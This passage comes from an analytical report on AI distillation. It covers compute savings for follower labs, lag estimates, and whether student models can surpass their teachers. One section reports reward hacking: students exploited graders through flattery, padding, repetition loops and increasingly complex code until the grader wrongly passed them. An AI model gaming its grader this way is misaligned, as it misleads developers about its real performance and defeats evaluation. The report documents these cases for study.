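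How much the student gains from such feedback is less clear. Cui and colleagues trained a student with 1.5 billion weights on the token scores of a teacher of the same size. The student's accuracy on recent problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. Some problems seemed solvable only after training, but none remained in that group once the researchers had given the untrained student up to 1,024 tries at these problems and checked the solutions by hand. The training had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the student to solve new problems. This is some evidence against the idea that better feedback compounds by itself, although the models were tiny and the experiment covered one round of training.

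### When the student exploits the grader

A grader only approximates what the developer wants, and RL trains the model to produce whatever scores well. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final model with fresh human judgments rather than relying on the reward.

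Something similar can happen when a student imitates a teacher. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) used a model with three billion weights as the ground truth. They trained a smaller teacher on its answers, then trained a student on the teacher, so they could measure the student's distance from both. When they trained the student for 50 passes on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually moved away from the ground truth. This did not happen with only one to three passes, or with fresh text for every batch. It was worse with fewer prompts and more answers to each. A follower with a fixed stock of API answers can guard against this by using varied prompts and few passes.

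On-policy distillation can also make students fall into loops. In one case reported by Yu and colleagues, the student repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The teacher scores each token given what the student has already written, and after many repetitions the most likely next token is another repetition. When the researchers gave the teacher these loops to continue, it kept repeating 93% of the time. The share of looping answers rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after, even though the student and teacher agreed almost perfectly on each token inside the loops. To counter this, the researchers concentrated training on the tokens where the two models disagreed most.

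Cui and colleagues saw a similar collapse with another pair of models. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit, compared with 2.1% of the teacher's. The teacher rarely wrote long, repetitive answers but scored them highly from the start, so a model that answers well can still be a bad grader. Excluding the answers that hit the limit raised average accuracy by about three points.

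Graders that use rubrics have their own weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as known ways for a student to raise its score. While working on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, researchers found that an agent filled its outputs with increasingly complex code until the grader wrongly passed them. Adding a simple style check stopped this.

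Some flaws in a grader do no damage, because RL can reinforce a trick only if the student produces it and the grader rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* looked for 14 kinds of trick in 174,760 sampled answers and found them in only 19.

A better grader helps, which is one reason a follower might want a frontier model as its grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares students trained with a weak grader and a stronger one, using a panel of still stronger models to check the points awarded. On medical questions, the panel rejected about 39% of the weak grader's newly awarded points early in training, and that share had risen by roughly 25 percentage points by the end. The student with the weak grader peaked early, while the one with the stronger grader was still improving when training stopped, though it also received some undeserved points. The stronger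 grader appears to have been GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that a follower can download and run on its own chips.

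## How much compute distillation saves

The compute saving factor is how many times more compute a follower would need to reach the same capability without distillation. With a factor of three, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does as well as it would with three tenths and no distillation. To measure the factor directly, a developer would have to train one model with a stronger model's answers and another without them, then increase the second model's compute until it matched the first. No developer is known to have published such a test at frontier scale. The evidence comes from comparisons between models that also differ in other ways, and from controlled experiments on small models.

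### Students beside their teachers

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that it had trained on R1's output. Epoch AI compared their scores with R1's on AIME problems, on GPQA and on MATH, an older set of competition problems:

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
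| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active weights are those the model uses for each token, and R1 has many more weights in total. The 32B student reaches 87% of R1's score on GPQA and a higher share on the other tests. The 1.5B student reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

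Epoch AI concludes that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for these scores several-fold on GPQA and by several factors of ten on MATH. It rightly finds this difference suspicious, because a saving that varies so much between tests is weak evidence about general capability. One likely reason for the difference is that GPQA depends more on facts, which are harder to distill than ways of working through problems.

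The table doesn't show the Qwen models' starting scores. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives one. A small model scored 14.6% on a popular maths test before DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model, and 45.8% afterwards. Turning that gain into a compute saving requires knowing how much ordinary training would have produced the same gain.

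It is also unclear how closely this case resembles distillation through an API. Epoch AI describes it as distillation from R1's full token probabilities, which an API customer can't get. But Epoch also describes the data as 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about four billion tokens in total, which sounds like ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text. If so, an API customer could do the same with any teacher whose reasoning traces are visible.

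Epoch AI looked for savings that hold across many skills and found two rough examples. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The speed of OpenAI's mini models suggests that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tests of knowledge.

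One case cuts the number of training tokens and the other cuts the number of weights, so their compute savings may differ. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens takes about a sixth of the compute. A model with a sixth of the weights saves as much only if its developer doesn't train it on more text, and developers often train small models for longer to reduce the compute needed to run them. Outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI used to train its mini models.

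Based on this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. It adds that a follower that wants only a narrow set of skills can save much more compute.

### Who pays for the teacher

Some published savings are far larger. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the compute needed to train an ordinary model with eight billion weights at 1.2 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and that for its distilled counterpart at about 622, a ratio of more than 1,900. But 622 GPU-hours is only enough to fine-tune an already pretrained model. The comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the student and to build the teacher.

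Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, count all of these costs. They worked at Apple and trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out:

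FLOPs ≈ 3 F(N_S) D_S + a F(N_T) D_S + b · 3 F(N_T) D_T

F(N) is the compute needed to run one token through a model with N weights. Training on a token takes about three times as much, because the algorithm also works backwards through the model to adjust the weights. N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The variable a is 1 if the student's developer supplies the compute to run the teacher, and b is 1 if the developer supplies the compute to train it. Otherwise they are 0.

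When b is 1, the developer would always get a better model of the same size by spending all the compute on ordinary pretraining instead of distillation. When the teacher already exists, distillation produces the better model, but only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that level, ordinary pretraining catches up, because the student is limited by what it can learn from the teacher, while a pretrained model can keep learning from more data.

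In this scheme, a follower that distills through an API is in the best position. The leader has trained the teacher and runs it on its own chips, so a and b are both zero for the follower, which pays money instead. Distillation therefore saves the follower compute mainly because the leader has already used its own.

The experiments are a limited guide to frontier models. Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many weights as their largest model. The researchers measured how well each student predicted web text, not how well it solved problems. They also used full probabilities, which an API doesn't provide.

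A larger project shows how much the compute used to run the teacher can matter. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) distilled Apertus-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, into three smaller ones. Each student trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teacher. The researchers say their models took two to ten times less compute than similar small models. The table compares the students with some of those models, first without the compute used to run the teacher and then with it. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

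| Distilled model | Comparison model | Scores | Saving without the teacher's run | Saving with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 4B | SmolLM3-3B | 61.5 and 60.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Apertus 1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.7 and 58.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Apertus 1.5B | EuroLLM-1.7B | 56.7 and 54.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Running the teacher once over the text took 1.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, more than the 0.8 × 10^22 used to train the 1.5B student. The last column counts the teacher's full run toward each student, which overstates the compute per student because all three shared that run. Together, training the three students and running the teacher took about 12% of the compute originally used to pretrain the teacher.

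Panferov and colleagues compared their models with other developers' models, not with versions of their own trained without the teacher. They also used only the most carefully filtered part of the original training text, so better data probably explains some of the saving. All three students scored below the teacher.

### Text from a closed model

Few experiments measure how much text from a leading closed model helps in training another model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on output from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the small model scored 0.8% before fine-tuning, 3.4% after fine-tuning on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% with the closed models' traces. On the harder MATH set, it scored 11% with final answers alone and only 12% to 16% with the traces.

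The traces raised scores by about 50 points on one test and by one to five points on the other. A model that gets fewer than one in 100 school problems right is probably not giving its answers in the expected format, so some of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning that format. The experiment doesn't show how much compute distillation saves, because it didn't compare training on the traces with extra ordinary training.

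Training a student on long traces also takes more compute. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, answer each question twice, once briefly and once with its reasoning. The reasoned answers were five to 20 times longer. The researchers then trained students with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights on each version and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

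Among students of equal size, those trained on the reasoning did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. At equal training compute, students trained on brief answers usually did better, because the developer could train a larger student. On general multiple-choice questions, for instance, a 7B student trained on brief answers matched a 3B student trained on reasoning while using a fifth of the training compute. The exception was open-ended tasks at 7B and above, where reasoning was worth the extra compute. Training on brief answers first, then on 25% to 50% reasoning data, kept most of the benefit.

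This result probably understates the value of traces to followers. Followers' models are far larger than 7B, and the gap in efficiency narrowed as the students grew. The researchers could also use ready-made Qwen models of any size, but a follower that wants a larger student has to pretrain it.

### One training run and the whole budget

Distillation may make one stage of training much cheaper while leaving the others as they were. If that stage takes a share s of the compute and distillation makes it k times cheaper, the overall saving factor is

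1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their compute for RL and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It argues that Chinese companies can distill the skills that this RL produces. If so, distillation saves more as RL's share of compute grows. Cutting RL compute tenfold would reduce a follower's total compute by a factor of 1.8 if RL takes half of it, but only 1.05 if RL takes a twentieth.

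Nathan Lambert expects the opposite in *How distillation is used today* (2026). He argues that distillation now matters most for the first examples in a new domain, such as hard physics problems. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive RL. As RL accounts for more of the final performance, he expects distillation to account for less. In the formula, his view corresponds to a small k. If a teacher cuts RL compute by a factor of only 1.5, total compute falls by a factor of 1.2 even when RL takes half of the original total.

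If teacher data mainly gives a model its start, the saving is closer to a fixed amount of compute than to a multiplier. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distillation in roughly these terms, as an efficient way to get a model to begin reasoning. If the head start is worth half of a follower's current compute, distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by 1.5. If the follower's compute then triples and the head start stays the same size, the multiplier falls to about 1.17.

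Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. If distillation cut the cost of those runs to a sixth, the upper bound from Olmo 3, the same R&D compute budget would cover only 1.23 times as much work at MiniMax and 1.11 times as much at Z.ai. Distillation can also reduce some other research costs.

Distillation could save more compute than this calculation implies. The calculation assumes that the follower keeps its recipe and reduces the compute for one stage, but a follower can also use distillation to get by with a smaller pretrained model, as the Qwen students did on MATH. Still, the calculation shows that a savings factor measured on a single run can't simply be applied to the tenfold gap, which is in total compute.

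### From a saving factor to months

A factor can be converted into a lag. Suppose the leader has compute L and the follower has F, and the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year. Effective compute means the amount of compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that needs half the compute for the same result doubles it. If today's algorithms are the yardstick, the leader had effective compute L / g^t a total of t years ago. A follower with saving factor d does as well as if it had dF. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the lag in years:

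t = ln(L / (dF)) / ln(g)

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year, g is 15. With a compute gap of ten and no distillation, the lag is ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. With a saving factor of three, it falls to ln(3.33) / ln(15) = 0.44 years, or 5.3 months. The table gives the lag in months for other values, with the compute gap kept at ten.

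| Saving factor d | g = 5 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distillation) | 17.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

Distillation saves 12 ln(d) / ln(g) months, regardless of the size of the compute gap. At g = 15 and d = 3, it saves 4.9 months whether the leader has eight or 16 times the follower's compute. With the 16-fold gap that 80,000 Hours gives for the United States and China, the lag is 12.3 months without distillation and 7.4 months with it.

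Every input is an estimate. The fivefold growth is close to the 4.8-fold rise in training compute that Epoch AI measured outside China up to January 2025, but it may not hold in 2026. The threefold gain from algorithms is rough. The formula also assumes that the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's. If they were six months behind, the lag would be 2.4 months longer at g = 15. The formula also leaves out the time a follower needs to collect answers, train and release a model. It therefore gives a lag of zero when d equals the compute gap, which is impossible because the student can't be trained until the teacher exists.

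Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, which allows a rough check. With g = 15, that lag implies a factor of 2.1 for a compute gap of 10 and 3.3 for a gap of 16. But these factors reflect everything that helps or hinders followers. Published research and tuning for benchmarks would raise them and slower algorithms would lower them, so distillation's own effect could be smaller or larger.

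Other writers have estimated how long the lag would be without help from the leaders, and their estimates can be converted into compute factors with the same formula. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Ahmed reported an estimate that curbs on distillation could widen the same gap to nine months. Both estimates imply that distillation saves three to six months, or a factor of about two to four at g = 15. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind and says it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. The seven extra months imply a factor of 4.9, but they reflect proven methods, shared training environments and stolen secrets as well as distillation.

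These factors depend heavily on g. Khan's figures imply a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2 at g = 5 and about 2.3 to 5.5 at g = 30. The estimates are also expert judgements, not measurements, so their agreement with Epoch AI's "several times" is weak support.

### Leaders distill too

Epoch AI points out that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. The d in the formula must therefore be the follower's saving divided by the leader's. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of six and the compute a leader needs by a factor of two, d is three.

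Leading labs clearly benefit from distilling their own models. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once its flagship, ahead of the larger Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. It also says leading labs keep some models internal to generate synthetic data. These labs can use their own models as teachers for on-policy distillation, which followers can't do with a closed American model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites one developer's report that on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of RL and gave better results.

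The follower has an advantage because it can learn from a model stronger than any it has built. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to use more compute to develop new skills before it can pass them on to its other models. The lag depends on how far this advantage outweighs the leader's full access to its own models, and none of the experiments above measures that.

### The provider's chips

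The formula also leaves out the compute that the leader uses to generate data for the follower. A follower that generates its own synthetic data has to run a large model on its own chips, but if it buys the data through an API, the model runs in the leader's data centre. CNAS notes that this frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other uses.

If a follower that uses a fifth of its chips to generate data moves all of that work to an API, it has 25% more compute for everything else, which is worth one month at g = 15. Any gain from better answers comes on top of that.

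At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the 130 to 325 billion tokens that Lambert's method implies for MiniMax would cost $2 million to $5 million, a small fraction of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. The real bill could be higher or lower, because resellers set their own prices and input tokens cost less than output tokens.

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone and gives Olmo 3 as an example. Its developers didn't have enough chips of their own, so they used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with cloud credits, to generate synthetic data. An API also lets a developer pay as it goes instead of committing to a large cluster. For a Chinese company with money but too few chips, Lambert thinks getting around a ban on API access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips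 and setting them up.

### What is still missing

Controlled studies so far mostly use small students, full access to the teacher and tests with short answers. The followers that matter for policy have large students and partial access, and they want skills such as carrying out long programming tasks. The studies also don't cover using a leader's model as a grader or data filter. CNAS suggests running more controlled experiments across methods and model sizes. These would at least show whether the factor by which distillation reduces compute rises or falls with scale, which matters more for the next few years than its exact value today.

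Even a well-measured factor wouldn't show how much followers need a leader's model. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, beyond which it made the student worse. Lambert reports that the open projects OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. If a follower could get most of the saving from an open-weight teacher, losing access to closed American models would raise its compute needs much less than the factor suggests.

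## Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student can beat its teacher on some tests but still be weaker overall. Even a student that is better overall can trail the frontier, because the leader has usually released a stronger model by the time the student is ready. Reports that a follower has passed an American model often don't make clear which of these has happened.

Microsoft's phi-4, a December 2024 model with 14 billion weights, beat its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two of the 13 tests in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). It scored 56.1 against 50.6 on GPQA and 80.4 against 74.6 on MATH. GPT-4o scored higher on the other 11, by only 0.2 points on one but by 39.4 to 3.0 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI had already released its reasoning model o1, so even a clear win over GPT-4o would not have put phi-4 at the frontier.

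Some comparisons measure the student against an older model than the one that taught it. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) describes a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights that beat GPT-4 on MATH after training on synthetic data from GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 it beat was an early version that scored 52.6, while its teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 64.5.

Kimi K3 shows the same problem at a much larger scale. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work, and none test cyber skills, biology or very long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Anthropic says Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers in the weeks before the release, but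 nobody outside Moonshot knows which Claude models, if any, Kimi K3 learned from.

### The imitation ceiling

A student that only copies its teacher should not become better than the teacher. If the teacher gets a certain kind of problem wrong 40% of the time, a perfect copy also gets it wrong 40% of the time. Where the teacher makes a mistake, training pushes the student away from the right answer.

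In the best-known experiment on this question, students fell well short of their teacher. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style, such as its confident tone and use of lists. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

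Narrow imitation worked much better. Training the same model on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised its score to 27%. The researchers concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and that followers would do better to build stronger pretrained models than to collect more answers.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) softened their verdict in the conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. The abstract no longer calls imitation a false promise, although the title still does, and they acknowledge that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions. They describe an imitation model as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model it copies. They also mention that a follower might do better by using the stronger model for feedback during reinforcement learning, which they had not tried.

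Followers now have better training data and much stronger pretrained models than Gudibande and colleagues had in 2023. DeepSeek trained R1's small students on roughly 27 times as much text as the most used in the 2023 experiment, and that text contained full reasoning traces instead of casual conversations. Kimi K3 has about 215 times as many weights as the experiment's largest model. R1's students improved a great deal at maths, so the experiment's finding that imitation does little for problem solving has not held up. Its finding that the pretrained model matters has held up better, since the smallest of those students lagged far behind R1.

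*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that distillation caps the student's performance, even though small sets of good examples are often enough to teach reasoning. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a student that learned from its teacher's token-by-token preferences averaged 58.96%, almost exactly the teacher's 58.98%. When the researchers used a teacher with nearly the same accuracy (58.92%) that they had trained to give shorter answers, the student reached only 56.88%. They think the shorter reasoning left out steps that the smaller student needed. A teacher's test score is therefore a poor predictor of its student's score.

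### Ways past the ceiling

To pass its teacher, a student needs something besides the teacher's ordinary answers, such as a check on which answers are right, knowledge from other models, or knowledge from its own pretraining.

The cheapest method is to train the student only on answers that pass a check. Suppose a teacher solves a certain maths problem 30% of the time. A student trained on all its attempts will also solve it about 30% of the time. If the follower instead asks 16 times and keeps only correct solutions, it has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7^16) of getting at least one. The student can then become more reliable than its teacher, because it never trains on a wrong solution. However, filtering can't produce a solution to a problem that the teacher never solves.

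Microsoft used this method for phi-4. Its researchers ran synthetic programs against tests, and for many questions they took the most common of several generated answers. They dropped questions where all the answers agreed, because these were too easy, and questions where the answers were entirely inconsistent. phi-4 did well on maths competitions held in November 2024, after the researchers had collected all the training data, so its MATH score probably doesn't come from having seen the test. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking answers, because Microsoft also filtered the web text heavily and used new post-training methods.

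A follower can also combine several teachers. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority answer is right 78% of the time. If the follower can check the answers, it finds a correct one 97% of the time. Real models share many mistakes because they train on much of the same text, so the gains are smaller. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) collected answers to 10,000 maths problems from 15 teachers and used a router, which chooses a suitable teacher for each prompt, to build a training set for each student. It compared this with using only the strongest teacher and with mixing strong and weak ones.

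Using several teachers could help followers more than leaders. A follower that ignores the providers' terms can take programming answers from one American company and maths answers from another, and might end up with a better all-round model than either. American leaders that respect each other's terms can't do this, although they can learn from open-weight Chinese models. The follower's model might still be no better than the best specialist in any one skill.

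Reinforcement learning after imitation has produced some of the clearest gains, because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether it resembles the teacher's. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) started from the 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The developers trained it with RL on maths and programming problems. These are the scores, in percent, on two years of the AIME competition and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test:

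| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student after imitation | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| Same student after RL | 82.2 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |

After RL, the student beat its teacher, R1, by 2.4 points on maths but trailed it on programming. The maths lead is small for a test with only 30 problems. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60% to 80% across repeated runs of the imitation-only student on AIME 2024. That spread implies a typical error of about six points for one run and two for an average of eight, which is nearly as large as the lead. The gains over the starting point, nine and 14 points, are harder to attribute to chance.

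RL doesn't always add this much. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested three versions of R1's 1.5-billion-weight student that other researchers had trained further with RL. The student scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 before the extra training, and the three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with margins of error of about five to eight points.

RL is also limited because the student can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. Before training, Skywork's developers had the 32-billion-weight student try each maths problem 16 times. It solved 42% of the problems every time and never solved 21%, so they discarded both groups and trained on the rest. Generating attempts then took 72% of the training time, and a follower has to do this on its own chips.

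A model can also be its own teacher. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a common form of self-distillation, in which two copies of one model work on the same task. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as a reference solution or the error message from a failed program, and the student copy learns to match the teacher without it. This raises the limit on the student's performance from what the model can do alone to what it can do with the extra information.

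*Rebellious Student* proposes going further by encouraging the student's disagreements with the teacher when the student's attempt is correct, treating them as a sign of its own reasoning. Suppose the student copy wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5, while the teacher copy gave it 0.1. On-policy distillation would score that token at −1.6 and make it less likely, but the new method would encourage it if the attempt reached the right answer. This method, too, relies on knowing which attempts were correct.

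Finally, a strong student can learn from a weak teacher without inheriting all its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

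Here the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

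GPT-4 could pass its weaker teacher because it had already learned the tasks in pretraining, so the weak labels only had to show it what the researchers wanted. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and looks for an explanation in the differences between what the two models know. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right 88% of the time, leaving room for the student to improve on both.

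A follower with little compute usually has a teacher that is stronger than its student. It might still benefit from this effect if it has pretrained a large model but is worse at post-training. Kimi K3 may be such a case. It has 2.8 trillion weights, while scaling01 cites a remark by the chief executive of Cursor, which makes programming tools, that Opus and GPT models are similar in size to his company's 1.5-trillion-weight model. But size is only a rough guide to what a model learned in pretraining, and scaling01 thinks the newest GPT models are larger.

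### Sonnet and Opus

The best-known example of a student passing its teacher is Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Opus. Nathan Lambert credits this largely to distillation. He argues in Interconnects that Chinese models could likewise pass the American frontier while relying on distillation, though he thinks this is unlikely and depends a lot on when each company releases its models.

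Lambert thinks this happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had not trained 3.5 Sonnet in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, one rumour he was denying was that Sonnet had learned from synthetic data made by an unreleased Opus 3.5. Outsiders can't check the training records. If Amodei is right, Sonnet only shows that a newer mid-sized model can beat an older large one.

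The comparison also overstates followers' prospects. Anthropic has full access to its own models and decides when to release each one. A follower that learns through an API has neither advantage, and its rival keeps improving.

### A moving frontier

Suppose a leader releases a model on 1 January. A follower spends January collecting answers, trains its student from February to April, and tests and releases it in May. If the student can only match its teacher, then on 1 June it matches a model that has been public for five months. In general, if C, T and R are the months that collection, training and release take, the follower's lag behind the public frontier is at least

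C + T + R

If the leader held its model for H months before releasing it, the follower's lag behind the leader's internal frontier is at least C + T + R + H. In the example, the follower is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 months behind the public frontier. If the leader finished the model on 1 November and held it for two months, the follower is seven months behind the internal frontier.

The three months for training is Epoch AI's round figure for a new training run. The months for collection and release are assumptions, although collection can start almost at once, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model showed. One example of the holding time comes from scaling01. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, though it isn't certain that they had exactly the same version. Leaders can also hold models back deliberately,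 which would lengthen H.

The minimum lag applies on the day the student comes out, and the lag then grows by a month each month until the follower's next release. A follower that overlaps its cycles and releases a student every four months is five months behind on each release day and nine months behind just before the next, for an average of seven months. Epoch AI also measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, but the inputs here are guesses, so the match is not evidence that copying explains the measured lag.

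A follower can shorten the cycle by pretraining a large model before the teacher exists, then redoing only the post-training when new answers arrive. If collection and post-training take a month each and release takes two weeks, the minimum falls from five months to two and a half. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just 49 days after Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, so if Kimi K3 learned from Opus 4.8, the whole cycle fit within those 49 days. Most of its training data was probably older.

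To reach the frontier, a student has to beat its teacher by more than the leader has improved in the meantime. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models gain 14.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's gain 25. Over a five-month cycle, that is about six points for OpenAI and ten for Anthropic. A student that beats its teacher by three points is still behind both companies' newest models. The leader can also use RL and self-distillation on its newer model, which makes the leader harder to catch.

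The minimum doesn't hold if the leader's next model is late or no better than its last. The student can then match the best public model five months after the teacher's release, and any improvement on the teacher puts the student ahead. The minimum also doesn't hold if the follower invents something the leader doesn't have, because the follower then no longer depends on the teacher for all its progress.

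### Overtaking

Epoch AI considers three ways for a company to compete with a leader that has ten times its compute. The company can innovate faster, copy the leader's methods or train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI thinks only faster innovation gives the company a chance of overtaking the leader, since copying and distillation mainly help it catch up.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute will innovate faster. Testing whether a new method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and leaders can pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important recent advances, including reasoning models. But a shortage of chips pushes companies to find efficient methods and try risky ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several techniques that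 other developers now use, including GRPO, the method behind Skywork's RL.

Epoch AI also notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. A company that distills needs less compute to catch up, so it has more left for original research. Suppose a follower has ten units of compute and needs six to catch up. If distillation halves that requirement, the follower has seven units left for original research instead of four. A leader with 100 units still has far more, so the follower would need better ideas or luck to overtake it. But the follower would be a few months behind, and a single breakthrough might put it ahead.

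Forecasts that Chinese models will overtake American ones also depend on the index. If current trends continue, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If followers are improving at their current speed partly by copying, it is doubtful on either index that the trend would continue past the leader, because a student learns less from its teacher as it approaches the teacher's level.

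## How much of followers' progress comes from distillation

In November 2026 a US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The Straits Times reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated how much of the progress came from distillation.

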